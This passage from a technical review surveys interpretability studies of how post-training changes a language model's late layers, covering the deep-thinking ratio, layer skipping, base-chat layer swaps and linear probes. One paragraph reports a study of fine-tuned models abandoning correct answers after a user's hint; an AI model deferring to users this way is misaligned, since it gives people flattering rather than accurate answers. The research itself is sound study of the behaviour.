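where $p_{t,\ell}$ is the prediction decoded from layer $\ell$ at position $t$, $L$ is the last layer and $H$ is entropy. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no token in common. The settling depth $c_t$ is the first layer at which this distance is 0.5 or less. A deep-thinking token is one whose settling depth falls in the last 15 percent of layers, and the deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response of $T$ tokens:

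$$\mathrm{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[c_t \ge \lceil 0.85\,L\rceil\big].$$

In a model with 36 layers, only layers 31 to 36 count as deep.

Suppose a model has ten layers and is choosing between "12" and "13". It ends up giving "13" a probability of 0.9.

| Layer | 1–6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "13" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Distance from the final prediction (bits) | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0 |

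The distance first falls below 0.5 at layer 9. The cutoff is also layer 9 (0.85 times 10, rounded up), so this is a deep-thinking token. If 38 of the 200 tokens in a response are deep-thinking tokens, the response's ratio is 0.19.

The threshold is loose. By this definition the model has "settled" at layer 9, although "12" still leads by 0.7 to 0.3. The definition also uses the first layer where the distance falls below the threshold, even if the distance rises again afterwards, whereas settling in the sense used so far requires the prediction to stay close in all later layers. If "13" had briefly reached 0.30 at layer 3 and then dropped back, the token would count as settled at layer 3.

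A high ratio, like a large convergence gap, could come from a fixed bonus, here 4.4 logits added to "13" on every prompt. The argument for linking the ratio to thinking therefore depends on how the ratio relates to correct answers.

### How the ratio relates to correct answers

Chen and colleagues tested eight model configurations. Six are OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at low, medium and high reasoning settings. The other two are Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They tested each one on three sets of competition math problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

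Each model answered every question 25 times. For each combination of model and test set, the experimenters sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. The average correlation over the 32 combinations was 0.687. Response length had an average correlation of −0.594, so longer responses were usually less accurate. The best measure of the model's confidence reached 0.605. The deep-thinking ratio correlated negatively with accuracy in only two cases, both on AIME 2024 (−0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking).

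These correlations look stronger than they are, because averaging within five groups removes most of the variation between individual responses. A correlation over five points must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and 12 of the 32 do. In 12 of the 32 combinations, brevity correlated with accuracy more strongly than the deep-thinking ratio did.

The correlation also depends on the distance used. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, it was 0.869 with Jensen–Shannon divergence. When Chen and colleagues switched to KL divergence and kept the other settings, it became −0.698. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a threshold of 0.5 does not test the same thing under both measures. Still, the reversal means this evidence does not carry over to the convergence gap, which also uses KL divergence.

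A higher ratio does not necessarily mean that a response involved more late-layer work in total. The paper includes two responses by GPT-OSS-120B to one geometry problem. The correct one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 percent, which implies about 700 deep-thinking tokens. The wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 percent, which implies about 3,900. The ratio is the share of tokens that are deep-thinking, so padding a response with easy words lowers it.

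The ratio falls when GPT-OSS-120B is told to reason harder, although it should rise if late settling is a sign of harder thinking. The low, medium and high settings use the same weights and differ only in the system prompt. On both AIME 2025 and GPQA, higher settings gave better accuracy and lower ratios. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens at higher settings, and they warn that ratios may not be comparable between models or modes.

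That warning applies to comparing base and post-trained models, and the study includes no base models. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) found with the logit lens that tokens settle late in most of six open models, only one of which was a base model. So even if late settling accompanies good reasoning, these results do not show that post-training created the connection.

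### Selecting responses by their first 50 tokens

A more practical experiment uses the ratio to choose among responses to the same question. Holding the question fixed removes one weakness of the correlations, which could partly reflect differences between easy and hard questions. A model starts 48 responses, and the experimenters rank them by the deep-thinking ratio of their first 50 tokens. The model finishes only the half with the higher ratios, and the experimenters take a majority vote among the final answers. This takes about half as much computation as finishing all 48.

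The table shows accuracy in percent for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. The self-certainty method, which ranks responses by the model's confidence, also uses only the first 50 tokens.

| Responses that vote | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 |
| Half with the highest deep-thinking ratio | 94.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 74.7 |
| Half with the highest self-certainty | 87.3 | 91.3 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
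| Shortest half | 87.3 | 88.0 | 77.3 | 73.3 |

Selection by the ratio matches or slightly beats the full vote on every test, and a smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern. The differences are small, however. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a gain of two percentage points is less than one problem. Chen and colleagues do not report a vote among a randomly chosen half, which would show how much the ranking contributes. The comparison with self-certainty suggests that the ranking contributes something, at least on the mathematics problems.

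The result for the 50-token prefix is harder to explain if the ratio measures effort. On AIME 2025, ranking responses by their first 50 tokens gave 94.7 percent, ranking by the whole response gave 94.0 percent, and prefixes of 100 to 2,000 tokens gave between 92.0 and 92.7 percent. The first 50 tokens are less than 1 percent of the average response, which has about 6,400. The correct response to the geometry problem opens with a plan to parse the geometry and define coordinates, when almost none of the mathematics has been done. The ratio may instead reflect how a response begins, which could predict success without measuring the work that follows.

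Other evidence suggests that the start of a response does carry some weak information about how it will go. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal states to predict whether its reasoning would eventually converge. After 50 tokens, they beat predictions from the visible text by only 0.074 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At token 150, the best score from any of the 28 layers was 0.608, at layer 20, which is before the last 15 percent of layers.

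### Which tokens settle late

If settling depth reflects difficulty, words that require more work should settle later than words that are easy to guess. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens to test this on four older open models, including Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, none of which was a reasoning model. The paper describes their predictions as guess-then-refine. The early layers have little context, so they tend to predict words that are common in text generally, and later layers replace most of these guesses.

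In Pythia's first layer, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75 percent of the top predictions, compared with about a third in the last layer. Later layers changed roughly 80 percent of these early predictions. Determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. In three-token facts such as "New York City", where the rest is easier to predict once "New" is in place, the first answer token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

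This supports a link between settling depth and difficulty, but only the difficulty of predicting the next word. A common word can settle early because the early layers favour it whatever the context. The model may need many layers to identify a rare word, even in a sentence that requires no reasoning. Since these patterns occur in models trained only to continue text, late settling does not require post-training.

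Chen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in one response by GPT-OSS-120B. Words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while answers and the tokens after plus and equals signs settled late. In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) reused the measure on three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but found that the most common deep tokens were spacing, punctuation and function words. They kept the threshold of 0.5 and the 15 percent window, but required the prediction to stay within the threshold in all later layers. Between 46 and 76 percent of tokens then counted as deep.

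Yauw and colleagues also looked for tokens whose final internal state was unusually informative about the correct answer. On average, 82 percent of these were deep-thinking tokens, which they take as evidence that tokens crucial to reasoning need more computation. But when up to three quarters of all tokens count as deep, much of this overlap would occur by chance. The measure alone is also little evidence of reasoning if a comma counts as deep thinking about as readily as an answer does.

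The disagreement may come from the models, the settling rule or the lens. Evidence from a different kind of model favours the more intuitive pattern. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) studied models that repeat the same layers until a token's internal state stops changing, so unlike ordinary transformers, they can use more rounds for some tokens than for others. Spaces took 3.58 rounds on average and words took 4.25, but punctuation took nearly as many as words, at 4.16.

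Some evidence suggests that late layers handle features specific to written reasoning. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) examined Qwen3 models with sparse autoencoders, which split an internal state into separately interpretable features. The features that distinguish thinking from non-thinking responses became easier to separate in later layers. The tokens associated with these features also shifted from content at layer 20 to structure at layer 30. This only modestly supports deliberation, because favouring the words that organise an argument could equally be an override.

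### Wrong answers settle slightly later

If late settling reflected successful effort, correct answers should settle later than wrong ones. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, found that correct answers settled slightly earlier. They used the tuned lens on five models answering questions with a fixed set of options, and recorded the layer from which the model's final choice stayed ranked first. They treated wrong answers as a sign of uncertainty.

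Wrong answers tended to settle later than right ones in 81 of the 85 combinations of model and test condition, but most of the correlations were below 0.3, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation. The probability of the chosen answer also rose sharply at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. Uncertainty therefore seems to delay the choice slightly without changing the overall course of the prediction. Huang and colleagues' commitment layers for Mistral showed a similar small delay.

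The study includes both the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B. The correlation between uncertainty and late settling averages about 0.26 in the base model and about 0.23 in the chat model, so post-training did not strengthen the link in this pair.

These results do not directly contradict the positive correlations for the deep-thinking ratio. Kim and colleagues measured a single answer letter with no written reasoning before it, and compared only the available options. The deep-thinking ratio averages over thousands of tokens of written reasoning and compares predictions over the whole vocabulary. A good response could contain many late-settling tokens even if its final answer settles early. But the direction of the relationship depends on what one measures, so late settling is an unreliable general sign of better thinking.

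### What happens when a layer is skipped

Skipping a layer tests its role more directly. Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on grade-school mathematics problems and recorded what each layer added to the residual stream. They then ran the same text again while passing the residual stream around one layer unchanged. If layer $\ell$ normally adds $\Delta_\ell$ and adds $\bar{\Delta}_\ell$ after the skip, the relative change is

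$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_\ell - \bar{\Delta}_\ell\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_\ell\rVert}.$$

A large value means layer $\ell$ depends on the skipped layer. Skipping layers in the first half changed later layers' contributions considerably, while skipping layers in the second half changed them much less. Yet the second-half layers mattered about as much as the first-half layers for the current prediction. They seem to make important adjustments largely independently of one another.

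In another version, the experimenters skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had hardly any effect, except for some layers near the top. This suggests that most of the later layers were not storing intermediate results for later tokens to use. However, part of the difference between early and late layers is mechanical, because later positions can read a layer's output only in the layers above it, and a late layer has fewer of those. The text was also fixed, whereas in ordinary use late layers help choose the next word, which then passes through every layer as input for everything that follows.

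Csordás and colleagues also asked whether harder problems use deeper layers. They combined each layer's effect on later positions into a depth score,

$$d = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\frac{e_\ell}{\sum_m e_m},$$

where $e_\ell$ is the size of layer $\ell$'s effect. If two layers out of ten mattered equally, layers 4 and 8, the score would be 6. A model that used deeper layers for harder problems would have a rising score. The score stayed flat as mathematics problems became more difficult and as factual questions required more steps, with 20 examples at each level.

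A related test measures the layer at which a model stops using information from each token of a problem. The experimenters replaced the residual stream at one token with an uninformative average, starting at different layers. In arithmetic problems, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of Llama, and replacing them later had little effect. If the model were solving a sum in steps, the numbers for later steps should matter until a deeper layer than the numbers for earlier steps. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but again the number of layers did not depend on how many steps the problem required.

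There are exceptions. Qwen 3 32B appeared to gather information in its early layers and combine much of it from around layer 40 onward. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that models used more layers to combine information across tokens as chains of relationships grew longer. In the same study, GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on this task adapted their use of depth most when training put few constraints on them to preserve general language ability. Training can therefore change how a model uses depth, so late settling could still be a sign of harder thinking.

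Post-training changed how models use their depth very little in the models where researchers have checked. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found nearly the same division between the two halves of the network in the chat version as in the base model. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found no significant difference in effective depth between models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and their base models. It also found that models used similar depth on a common-sense test, grade-school mathematics and AIME problems. The comparisons with base models are more relevant to post-training than the deep-thinking ratio is, because they compare each model before and after it.

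Reasoning models seem to handle harder problems mainly by writing more. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) sorted math problems by the number of equations involved. Without written reasoning, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 45.5 percent on one-equation problems to 15.4 percent on problems with seven or more. With written reasoning, accuracy stayed between 82 and 88 percent, while the average response grew from 558 to 839 tokens. Total computation can therefore grow without any single token using more depth.

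### Necessary layers and new computation

Late layers can be necessary for the right output without doing a new step of reasoning. Suppose that halfway through a model "Rome" leads "Paris" by 2 logits, and that six late layers each raise "Paris" by 1, so "Paris" finishes 4 logits ahead. Removing all six would leave "Rome" ahead. But removing any one would still leave "Paris" ahead by 3 and wouldn't change what the other five contribute, so none of the six builds on another's result.

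This resembles the account in Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. When they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in several base models, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy. The first layer was a clear exception, as was the last in some models. Lad and colleagues propose that the second half of a model first turns features into predictions, with many components each promoting particular tokens, and that the final layers then sharpen these predictions, partly by suppressing unwanted tokens.

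If the late layers were doing a multi-step calculation in the pastry problem, one might add 204 and 160 to get 364, and a later one might add 330 to reach 694. Skipping the earlier of these layers would change what the later one contributes, because the later one would no longer receive 364. Csordás and colleagues looked for this kind of dependence in the second half of Llama and mostly failed to find it.

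Late layers that work independently of each other can still do useful calculations. A single late layer might receive all three prices in the residual stream and raise the logit of the correct first digit in one step. It would not need another late layer, so it could be classified as refinement in the skipping experiment. The evidence counts against long chains of new reasoning steps in the late layers, but not against one-step calculations.

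An experimenter could test for such a calculation by changing one price and checking whether the late layers now favour the new correct digit. They would also have to check that the upstream state didn't already contain the total, because if it did, the late layers might only be reading it out. Even if both checks succeed, the base model's late layers might have the same ability. The experimenter could test this by giving them the same upstream state and checking whether they also favour the correct digit.

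## Moving late layers between base and chat models

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou swaps entire late layers, not just their MLPs. Zhou compares what a chat model's late layers add when given the base model's upstream state with what they add when given the chat model's own.

Other researchers had already used half of this design. The blog post *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* ran a base model's activations through a chat model's remaining layers, but only as a baseline for other methods of comparing the two models.

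### The four combinations

Zhou first finds a position where the two models disagree. Both models read the same prompt as plain text, and each extends it by repeatedly choosing its most probable token. The two responses are identical up to the first disagreement, so at that point both models have read exactly the same text. Let $t^+$ be the post-trained model's choice there and $t^-$ the base model's. For an upstream state $U$ and a set of late layers $L$, the margin between the two tokens is

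$$Y(U,L) = \mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^+) - \mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^-).$$

A positive margin means that this combination prefers the post-trained model's token. With $B$ for the base model and $P$ for the post-trained one, there are four combinations, and they give two measurements of what the new late layers add:

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B,L_P) - Y(U_B,L_B), \qquad \Delta_P = Y(U_P,L_P) - Y(U_P,L_B).$$

The interaction is the difference between them:

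$$C = \Delta_P - \Delta_B.$$

If $C$ is near zero, the late change is portable, meaning it works about as well on the base model's state as on the chat model's. If $C$ is positive, the change works better on the chat model's state.

Zhou set the boundary at about 60 percent of each model's depth, or layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The exchange replaces the state at every position in the text, and the late layers then recompute their attention from the new states. All four combinations use the post-trained model's unembedding matrix, so a difference between the two models' matrices cannot produce the interaction. Using the base model's matrix instead gives almost the same result.

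### The average over five pairs of models

Zhou ran the exchange on the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. Half of the 600 prompts were conversational, a quarter asked for a particular format and a quarter tested safety. On average, the chat model's late layers raised the margin by 0.759 logits on the base model's state and by 2.439 on their own, so

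$$C = 2.439 - 0.759 = 1.680, \qquad \frac{0.759}{2.439} \approx 0.31.$$

About 31 percent of the late layers' effect therefore carries over to the base model's state. The chat model's late layers multiply the odds of the chat model's token over the base model's token by about 2 on the base model's state and by about 11 on the chat model's state. The interaction was positive in all five pairs, from 1.253 in Llama to 2.534 in Mistral, and the share that carries over ranged from about 20 to 44 percent.

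The full change from base model to chat model was 4.991 logits. Subtracting the 2.439 that the late layers add on their own state leaves 2.552, which is the effect of feeding the chat model's upstream state into the base model's late layers. To see what this means for the choice of token, suppose the base model prefers its own token by 2 logits. The average effects would then give these margins:

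| | Base model's late layers | Chat model's late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's upstream state | −2.00 | −1.24 |
| Chat model's upstream state | +0.55 | +2.99 |

In this example, replacing the upstream state alone would change the preferred token, but replacing the late layers alone would not. About half of the total change comes from replacing the upstream state alone, 15 percent from replacing the late layers alone, and the remaining third occurs only when both are replaced. This is evidence against the view that the whole effect of post-training occurs near the output.

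*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in a smaller experiment of a different kind. It combined layers from a model trained to track a running state with layers from a weaker model. The stronger model's early and middle layers could drive the weaker model's late layers, but its late layers could not make up for the weaker model's early ones.

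The interaction also affects which token ranks first. Swapping in the chat model's late layers moved the chat model's token to first place in 22.3 percent of cases on the base model's state, compared with 51.3 percent on the chat model's own state. The late layers changed the top token almost as often on the base state (48.6 percent of cases) as on the chat state (52.9 percent). Nearly all of the changes on the chat state led to the chat model's token, but more than half of those on the base state led to some other token.

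These choices have a modest effect on later accuracy. In a separate test on grade-school mathematics, Zhou found the first point where the base and chat models disagreed about content, forced one model's token there, and let the chat model finish the response. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 74.9 percent of the problems correctly after its own token and 71.7 percent after the base model's, so it could usually recover from the base model's choice.

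The 31 percent figure may not apply to questions that require knowledge or reasoning. In the first version of the paper, Zhou tested another 5,889 disagreements, most of them from multiple-choice knowledge questions and grade-school mathematics. The chat model's late layers lowered the margin by 1.176 logits when run on the base model's state. The interaction was 1.812, which implies that they raised it by only 0.636 on their own model's state. If the late layers added a fixed bonus to the chat model's preferred tokens, the effect should not have reversed direction. But the late layers also contributed little to these choices in their own model, and they should have contributed more if they were mainly responsible for the chat model's answers to hard questions. Many of the disagreements may still have been about wording.

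The size of the interaction also depends on how many layers are swapped. It stayed positive at every boundary from 40 percent of the depth onward, but fell to 0.340 when Zhou swapped only the final layer. The drop shows that the late layers' dependence on the state they receive from earlier layers involves much more than a last adjustment before the output. The final layer's contribution does not necessarily transfer more easily between models, because one layer can do less than thirteen.

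### Whether a hybrid is a fair test

A positive interaction might only mean that the two halves of a hybrid fit badly, for example because the chat model holds the same information as the base model in rotated coordinates. Zhou tested for this by fitting the best rotation between the two models' states on half of the prompts and applying it to the rest. The interaction barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615. The effect also increased smoothly as the state moved from base to chat.

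Another control replaced the real difference between the states with random changes of the same size, which produced an interaction 0.31 times as large. Disturbing the states in any way could therefore account for some of the measured interaction, but probably not most of it.

Some independent evidence suggests that hybrids keep working. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) exchanged blocks of layers between base models and versions trained further only with supervised fine-tuning. Replacing the last fifth of the layers in OLMo 2 13B lowered its score on a broad knowledge test by only 0.002. The hybrid clearly still worked, although a multiple-choice score may be insensitive to the changes that Zhou measured. However, *Represented but misread* (2026) reports an exchange involving authorship judgments in which the hybrid moved well past the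 fine-tuned model's result, so some effects come from the combination rather than from either model alone.

The choice of positions could also bias the result. At a disagreement, each model prefers its own token by definition, which pushes $Y(U_P,L_P)$ up and $Y(U_B,L_B)$ down. Written out in full, the interaction is

$$C = Y(U_P,L_P) + Y(U_B,L_B) - Y(U_P,L_B) - Y(U_B,L_P),$$

so these two biases partly cancel. Zhou also sampled later disagreements at random and found an interaction 56 percent as large as at the first one. When Zhou scored the same pair of tokens at an earlier position, before the models disagreed, only 3 percent remained. The effect is therefore real at points of disagreement, but the headline number overstates it for a typical one.

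First disagreements are also an unusual sample because, in the five pairs, 31 to 60 percent of them occur at the first token of the response, where the models are often choosing how to open a reply. Zhou also gives both models plain text without the chat template, because the exchange requires identical tokens at every position. In the earlier replay experiment, late settling shrank by more than half without the template, so the interaction could differ in normal use.

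All of these figures describe the choice of a token after a fixed text. Zhou extended the test to short passages by measuring the probability each combination assigned to a prewritten continuation, and the interaction was still positive after eight tokens. But the hybrids did not generate their own responses. In a related experiment that did generate text, *Beyond Learning* (2026) transplanted components from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B into its base model and closed only 20 to 33 percent of the gap between them on outputs of 128 to 512 tokens.

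The models in Zhou's study are also small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and none is a mixture-of-experts model. One author produced nearly all the measurements, so it would be worthwhile for another group to repeat the main experiment.

### Seven models made from one base

Further training does not always produce a positive interaction. Zhou compared seven post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 1,400 prompts and the same boundary. They were Meta's chat model, the chat model Hermes 3, three successive stages of Tülu 3, a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and OpenMath2, fine-tuned on mathematics. The interaction ranged from −0.535 for OpenMath2 to +2.202 for the finished Tülu model. It was strongly positive for the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, as it was for the chat models.

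The first version of the paper reports the two late effects separately, in logits, for five of these models on prompts that give instructions or ask for a format.

| Model | Late layers on base state | Late layers on own state | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat model | +1.018 | +2.070 | +1.053 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | +0.608 | +0.895 | +0.287 |
| Tülu 3 after preference training | +1.065 | +2.196 | +1.131 |
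| Tülu 3, finished | +1.041 | +2.407 | +1.365 |
| OpenMath2 | +1.411 | +1.052 | −0.358 |

In the Tülu models, most of the growth after supervised fine-tuning is in the interaction, the part that depends on upstream state. The interaction rises by more than 1 logit, while the portable part rises by about 0.4 and then levels off. OLMo 2 shows a similar progression. However, each stage builds on the one before and uses different data, so the comparison does not show that preference training itself creates the dependence.

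Later training need not have this effect on every task. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, ran a similar four-way exchange between two post-training stages of Olmo 3 7B on addition problems. The interaction was close to zero (−0.025 nats). The change was in the working the models wrote out. Successive stages did about equally well when Dalton gave them the same working, and all of them did best with working from the finished model.

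OpenMath2 is the clearest example of a large late-layer effect that barely depends on the changes to earlier layers. On mathematics prompts, its late layers raised the margin by 3.430 logits on the base model's state and by 3.275 on its own. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, was −0.154, with an interval from −0.450 to +0.128. The instruction-following models had an average interaction of 1.670 on the same kind of prompt, so the subject matter alone does not explain why OpenMath2 is different.

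This result fits the override reading better than any of Zhou's other results do, but a change that can be moved between models is not necessarily simple. OpenMath2's late layers might make the usual openings of a solution more likely or, as in the pastry problem, calculate from amounts already in the base model's state. Zhou suggests that the base model had already done enough of the mathematics, and that fine-tuning mainly improved how the late layers read it out.

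The near-zero result is also less certain for passages than for single tokens. Over eight tokens, OpenMath2's interaction was −4.67 with its own unembedding matrix and +1.81 with the base model's. Because the sign depends on which matrix converts the final state into scores, the interaction is weak evidence about how computation is divided within the model.

Zhou also trained two more versions of the base model, one on code and one on biomedical text, without teaching them to follow instructions. Each became nearly 5 percent better at predicting text in its subject. On the general prompts, the interaction was −0.002 for the code version and +0.018 for the biomedical version, so continued training alone did not produce the pattern that the chat models show. On biomedical prompts, however, the biomedical version's interaction was +0.283.

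### Identical responses requested in two ways

Released models differ in their data, training methods and amount of training, so comparing them cannot show what causes the dependence. Zhou therefore used LoRA to train the base models Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B in a controlled experiment that varied only the form of the request.

Each problem in the training set had four versions of the same answer: plain text, a JSON object, XML and the answer written backwards. In the familiar condition, the prompt contained an ordinary instruction to use one of these formats. In the novel condition, a meaningless code such as "::DAX::" replaced the instruction, and the model had to learn which format each code stood for. Both conditions used the same problems, target responses and number of training steps. Zhou trained three pairs from each base model, with a different random seed for each pair.

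With both kinds of request, the fine-tuned models used the right format at least 99.8 percent of the time on new problems in every run. But the codes made the late layers depend much more on their own upstream state. Compared with familiar instructions, the codes raised the interaction by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. The increase ranged from 2.09 to 9.50 logits across the six pairs.

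The likely reason is that the base model's upstream state already represents a request for JSON, so newly trained late layers can use that information. With "::DAX::", the base model's state may record the letters but not that they mean JSON. The fine-tuned model's earlier layers can learn to translate the code, and its late layers can then use the translation. When those late layers receive the base model's state instead, the translation is missing.

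The size of the interaction is harder to interpret than the difference between the two conditions. In Llama, the interaction was negative in five of the six fine-tuned models, including two of the three that learned codes. In those five, the late layers had more effect on the base model's state than on their own model's state, perhaps because the earlier layers had already made part of the same change. Zhou also changed the comparison token after a first analysis. A check that uses only the target token's logit doesn't depend on that choice, and still gives average increases of 2.15 logits in Qwen and 4.13 in Llama.

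The task in this experiment is easy enough for a lookup table with four entries, since each of the four codes stands for one format and the interaction concerns only the first token of the response. Yet learning it shifted the interaction by more than the average interaction in the five chat models, although the two experiments use different comparison tokens. A large dependence on upstream state is therefore not evidence that the late layers are solving a difficult problem.

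### What a positive interaction shows

A positive interaction is evidence against an override that sits entirely in the late layers and ignores their input. The effect of such an override should carry over in full when the late layers are moved, but in the five chat models less than a third of the effect did. Training experiments also suggest that changes near the output are not enough. When Zhao and colleagues trained LoRA weights in only the last fifth of OLMo 2 1B's layers, the model scored 13.5 percent on grade-school mathematics, compared with 19 percent when they spread a similar number of weights over all the layers.

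But an override can also have two parts. The chat model's early layers might set a flag, such as "this is a request to an assistant", and its late layers might apply a simple bonus whenever the flag is present. Let $s$ be 1 if the upstream state contains the flag and 0 if it does not, and suppose the chat model's late layers add

$$a + b\,s$$

to the margin, compared with the base model's late layers. If only the chat model's early layers set the flag, then $\Delta_B = a$, $\Delta_P = a + b$ and $C = b$. With $a = 0.759$ and $b = 1.680$, this edit reproduces the five-pair average exactly, although it contains only two numbers and one yes-or-no signal.

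Deliberation could produce the same average. In the pastry problem, the chat model's early layers might put the three prices into a form that its late layers can add. If the late layers were given the base model's state instead, they would lack their usual input and have less effect. We therefore can't tell from an average of margins, or from the convergence gap, whether the late layers add a simple bonus or perform a calculation.

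Nonlinearity can produce an interaction without either a flag or a calculation. Suppose the late layers always add the same vector, which favours the chat model's token by 12 units before the final normalisation. If normalisation divides by 6 when the upstream state comes from the base model and by 4 when it comes from the chat model, the vector adds 2 logits in the first case and 3 in the second. The interaction is 1 logit, although the late layers did the same thing both times. The measured effects differ by a factor of 3.2, so normalisation alone is an unlikely explanation. But MLPs are also nonlinear, and they can turn a small difference in input into a large difference in output.

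The idea of an early flag has some experimental support. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why models abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". They computed the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and its base model at layer 12, then added this single vector to the base model. On 120 test items, the altered base model gave the hinted answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the fine-tuned model. The vector did not fully reproduce fine-tuning, because without the hint the altered base model answered only 40 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 79 percent for the fine-tuned model.

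Copying the base model's query and output weights for the relevant attention heads into the fine-tuned models hardly changed how often those models followed hints. The base model seems to have already had most of the necessary mechanisms, and fine-tuning made them active in the chat format. In Zhou's experiment, such a change would appear mainly as an effect of the upstream state alone. A positive interaction also requires the late layers to have changed. Gupta and colleagues therefore show that a simple early signal can have a large effect, but they don't show that such a signal explains the interaction.

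*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B have similar late-layer activations on web text but different ones on instructions. This suggests that the change in late layers depends on the kind of input. Either a flag that marks the input as an instruction or a calculation that runs only on instructions would produce this pattern.

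A more direct test would add one fixed vector for each prompt type to the base model's upstream state, then run the chat model's late layers on the result. If this restored the layers' full effect on new prompts, a flag marking the prompt type would be enough. If the vector had to differ from one problem to the next, the late layers would depend on information about the particular problem.

The closest existing experiment is in the first version of Zhou's paper. Zhou compared five post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the base model and looked for the main directions in which their internal states differed at layer 29. Adding only the part of the difference along 256 of 4,096 directions recovered 63 percent of the margin missing from the hybrid. Adding the complete difference recovered 93 percent, and adding random changes recovered nothing. The missing signal is therefore fairly compact,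 but the amount added along each direction could vary with the prompt, so the signal could carry much more information than a single flag. Layer 29 is also close to the output, so the signal may include results that layers 19 to 28 had already computed.

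## Information a model represents but does not use in its answer

A base model might represent the answer to a question, such as 408 in the multiplication example, but not give it. If post-training improves the answer only by changing the readout, neither "adding computation" nor "reweighting what the base model already predicted" describes the change well.

Researchers look for such information with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal states. A probe takes the residual stream $h$ at one layer and position and computes a score $w \cdot h + b$, where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If the score separates new examples correctly, the state contains information that distinguishes them. The model may still not use that information, so researchers compare the probe's predictions with the model's answers.

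In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock makes this comparison for six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The two tasks are judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text and judging whether a negated statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," is true. On average, post-training made the models worse at judging authorship, but it made several much better at judging negated statements.

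### Separating sensitivity from bias

A model that always answers "human" may be unable to tell the texts apart, or it may only have a strong preference for that word. To separate these cases, Laubrock gives each text a score,

$$s = \ln P(\text{"AI"}) - \ln P(\text{"human"}),$$

and calculates how often a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. This proportion is called the AUC. The sensitivity of the answers is then

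$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A $d'$ of 0 is chance, and a $d'$ of 1 means that the AI text scores higher about 76 percent of the time. A negative value means that the model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round.

Suppose two human texts score −3 and −2, and two AI texts score −2.5 and −1. The model answers "human" for all four, but the AI text scores higher in three of the four human–AI pairs, so $d'$ is about 0.95. If post-training adds 5 to every score, all four answers change to "AI", but $d'$ stays the same.

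This makes $d'$ a useful test of the override reading. A fixed bonus for one answer word changes the bias but not $d'$, so if $d'$ changes on identical prompts, post-training must have affected some texts differently from others.

### Judging who wrote a text

The authorship task used 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Probes two thirds of the way through the network reached a median $d'$ of 1.35 on the messages, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near chance, and many were below it.

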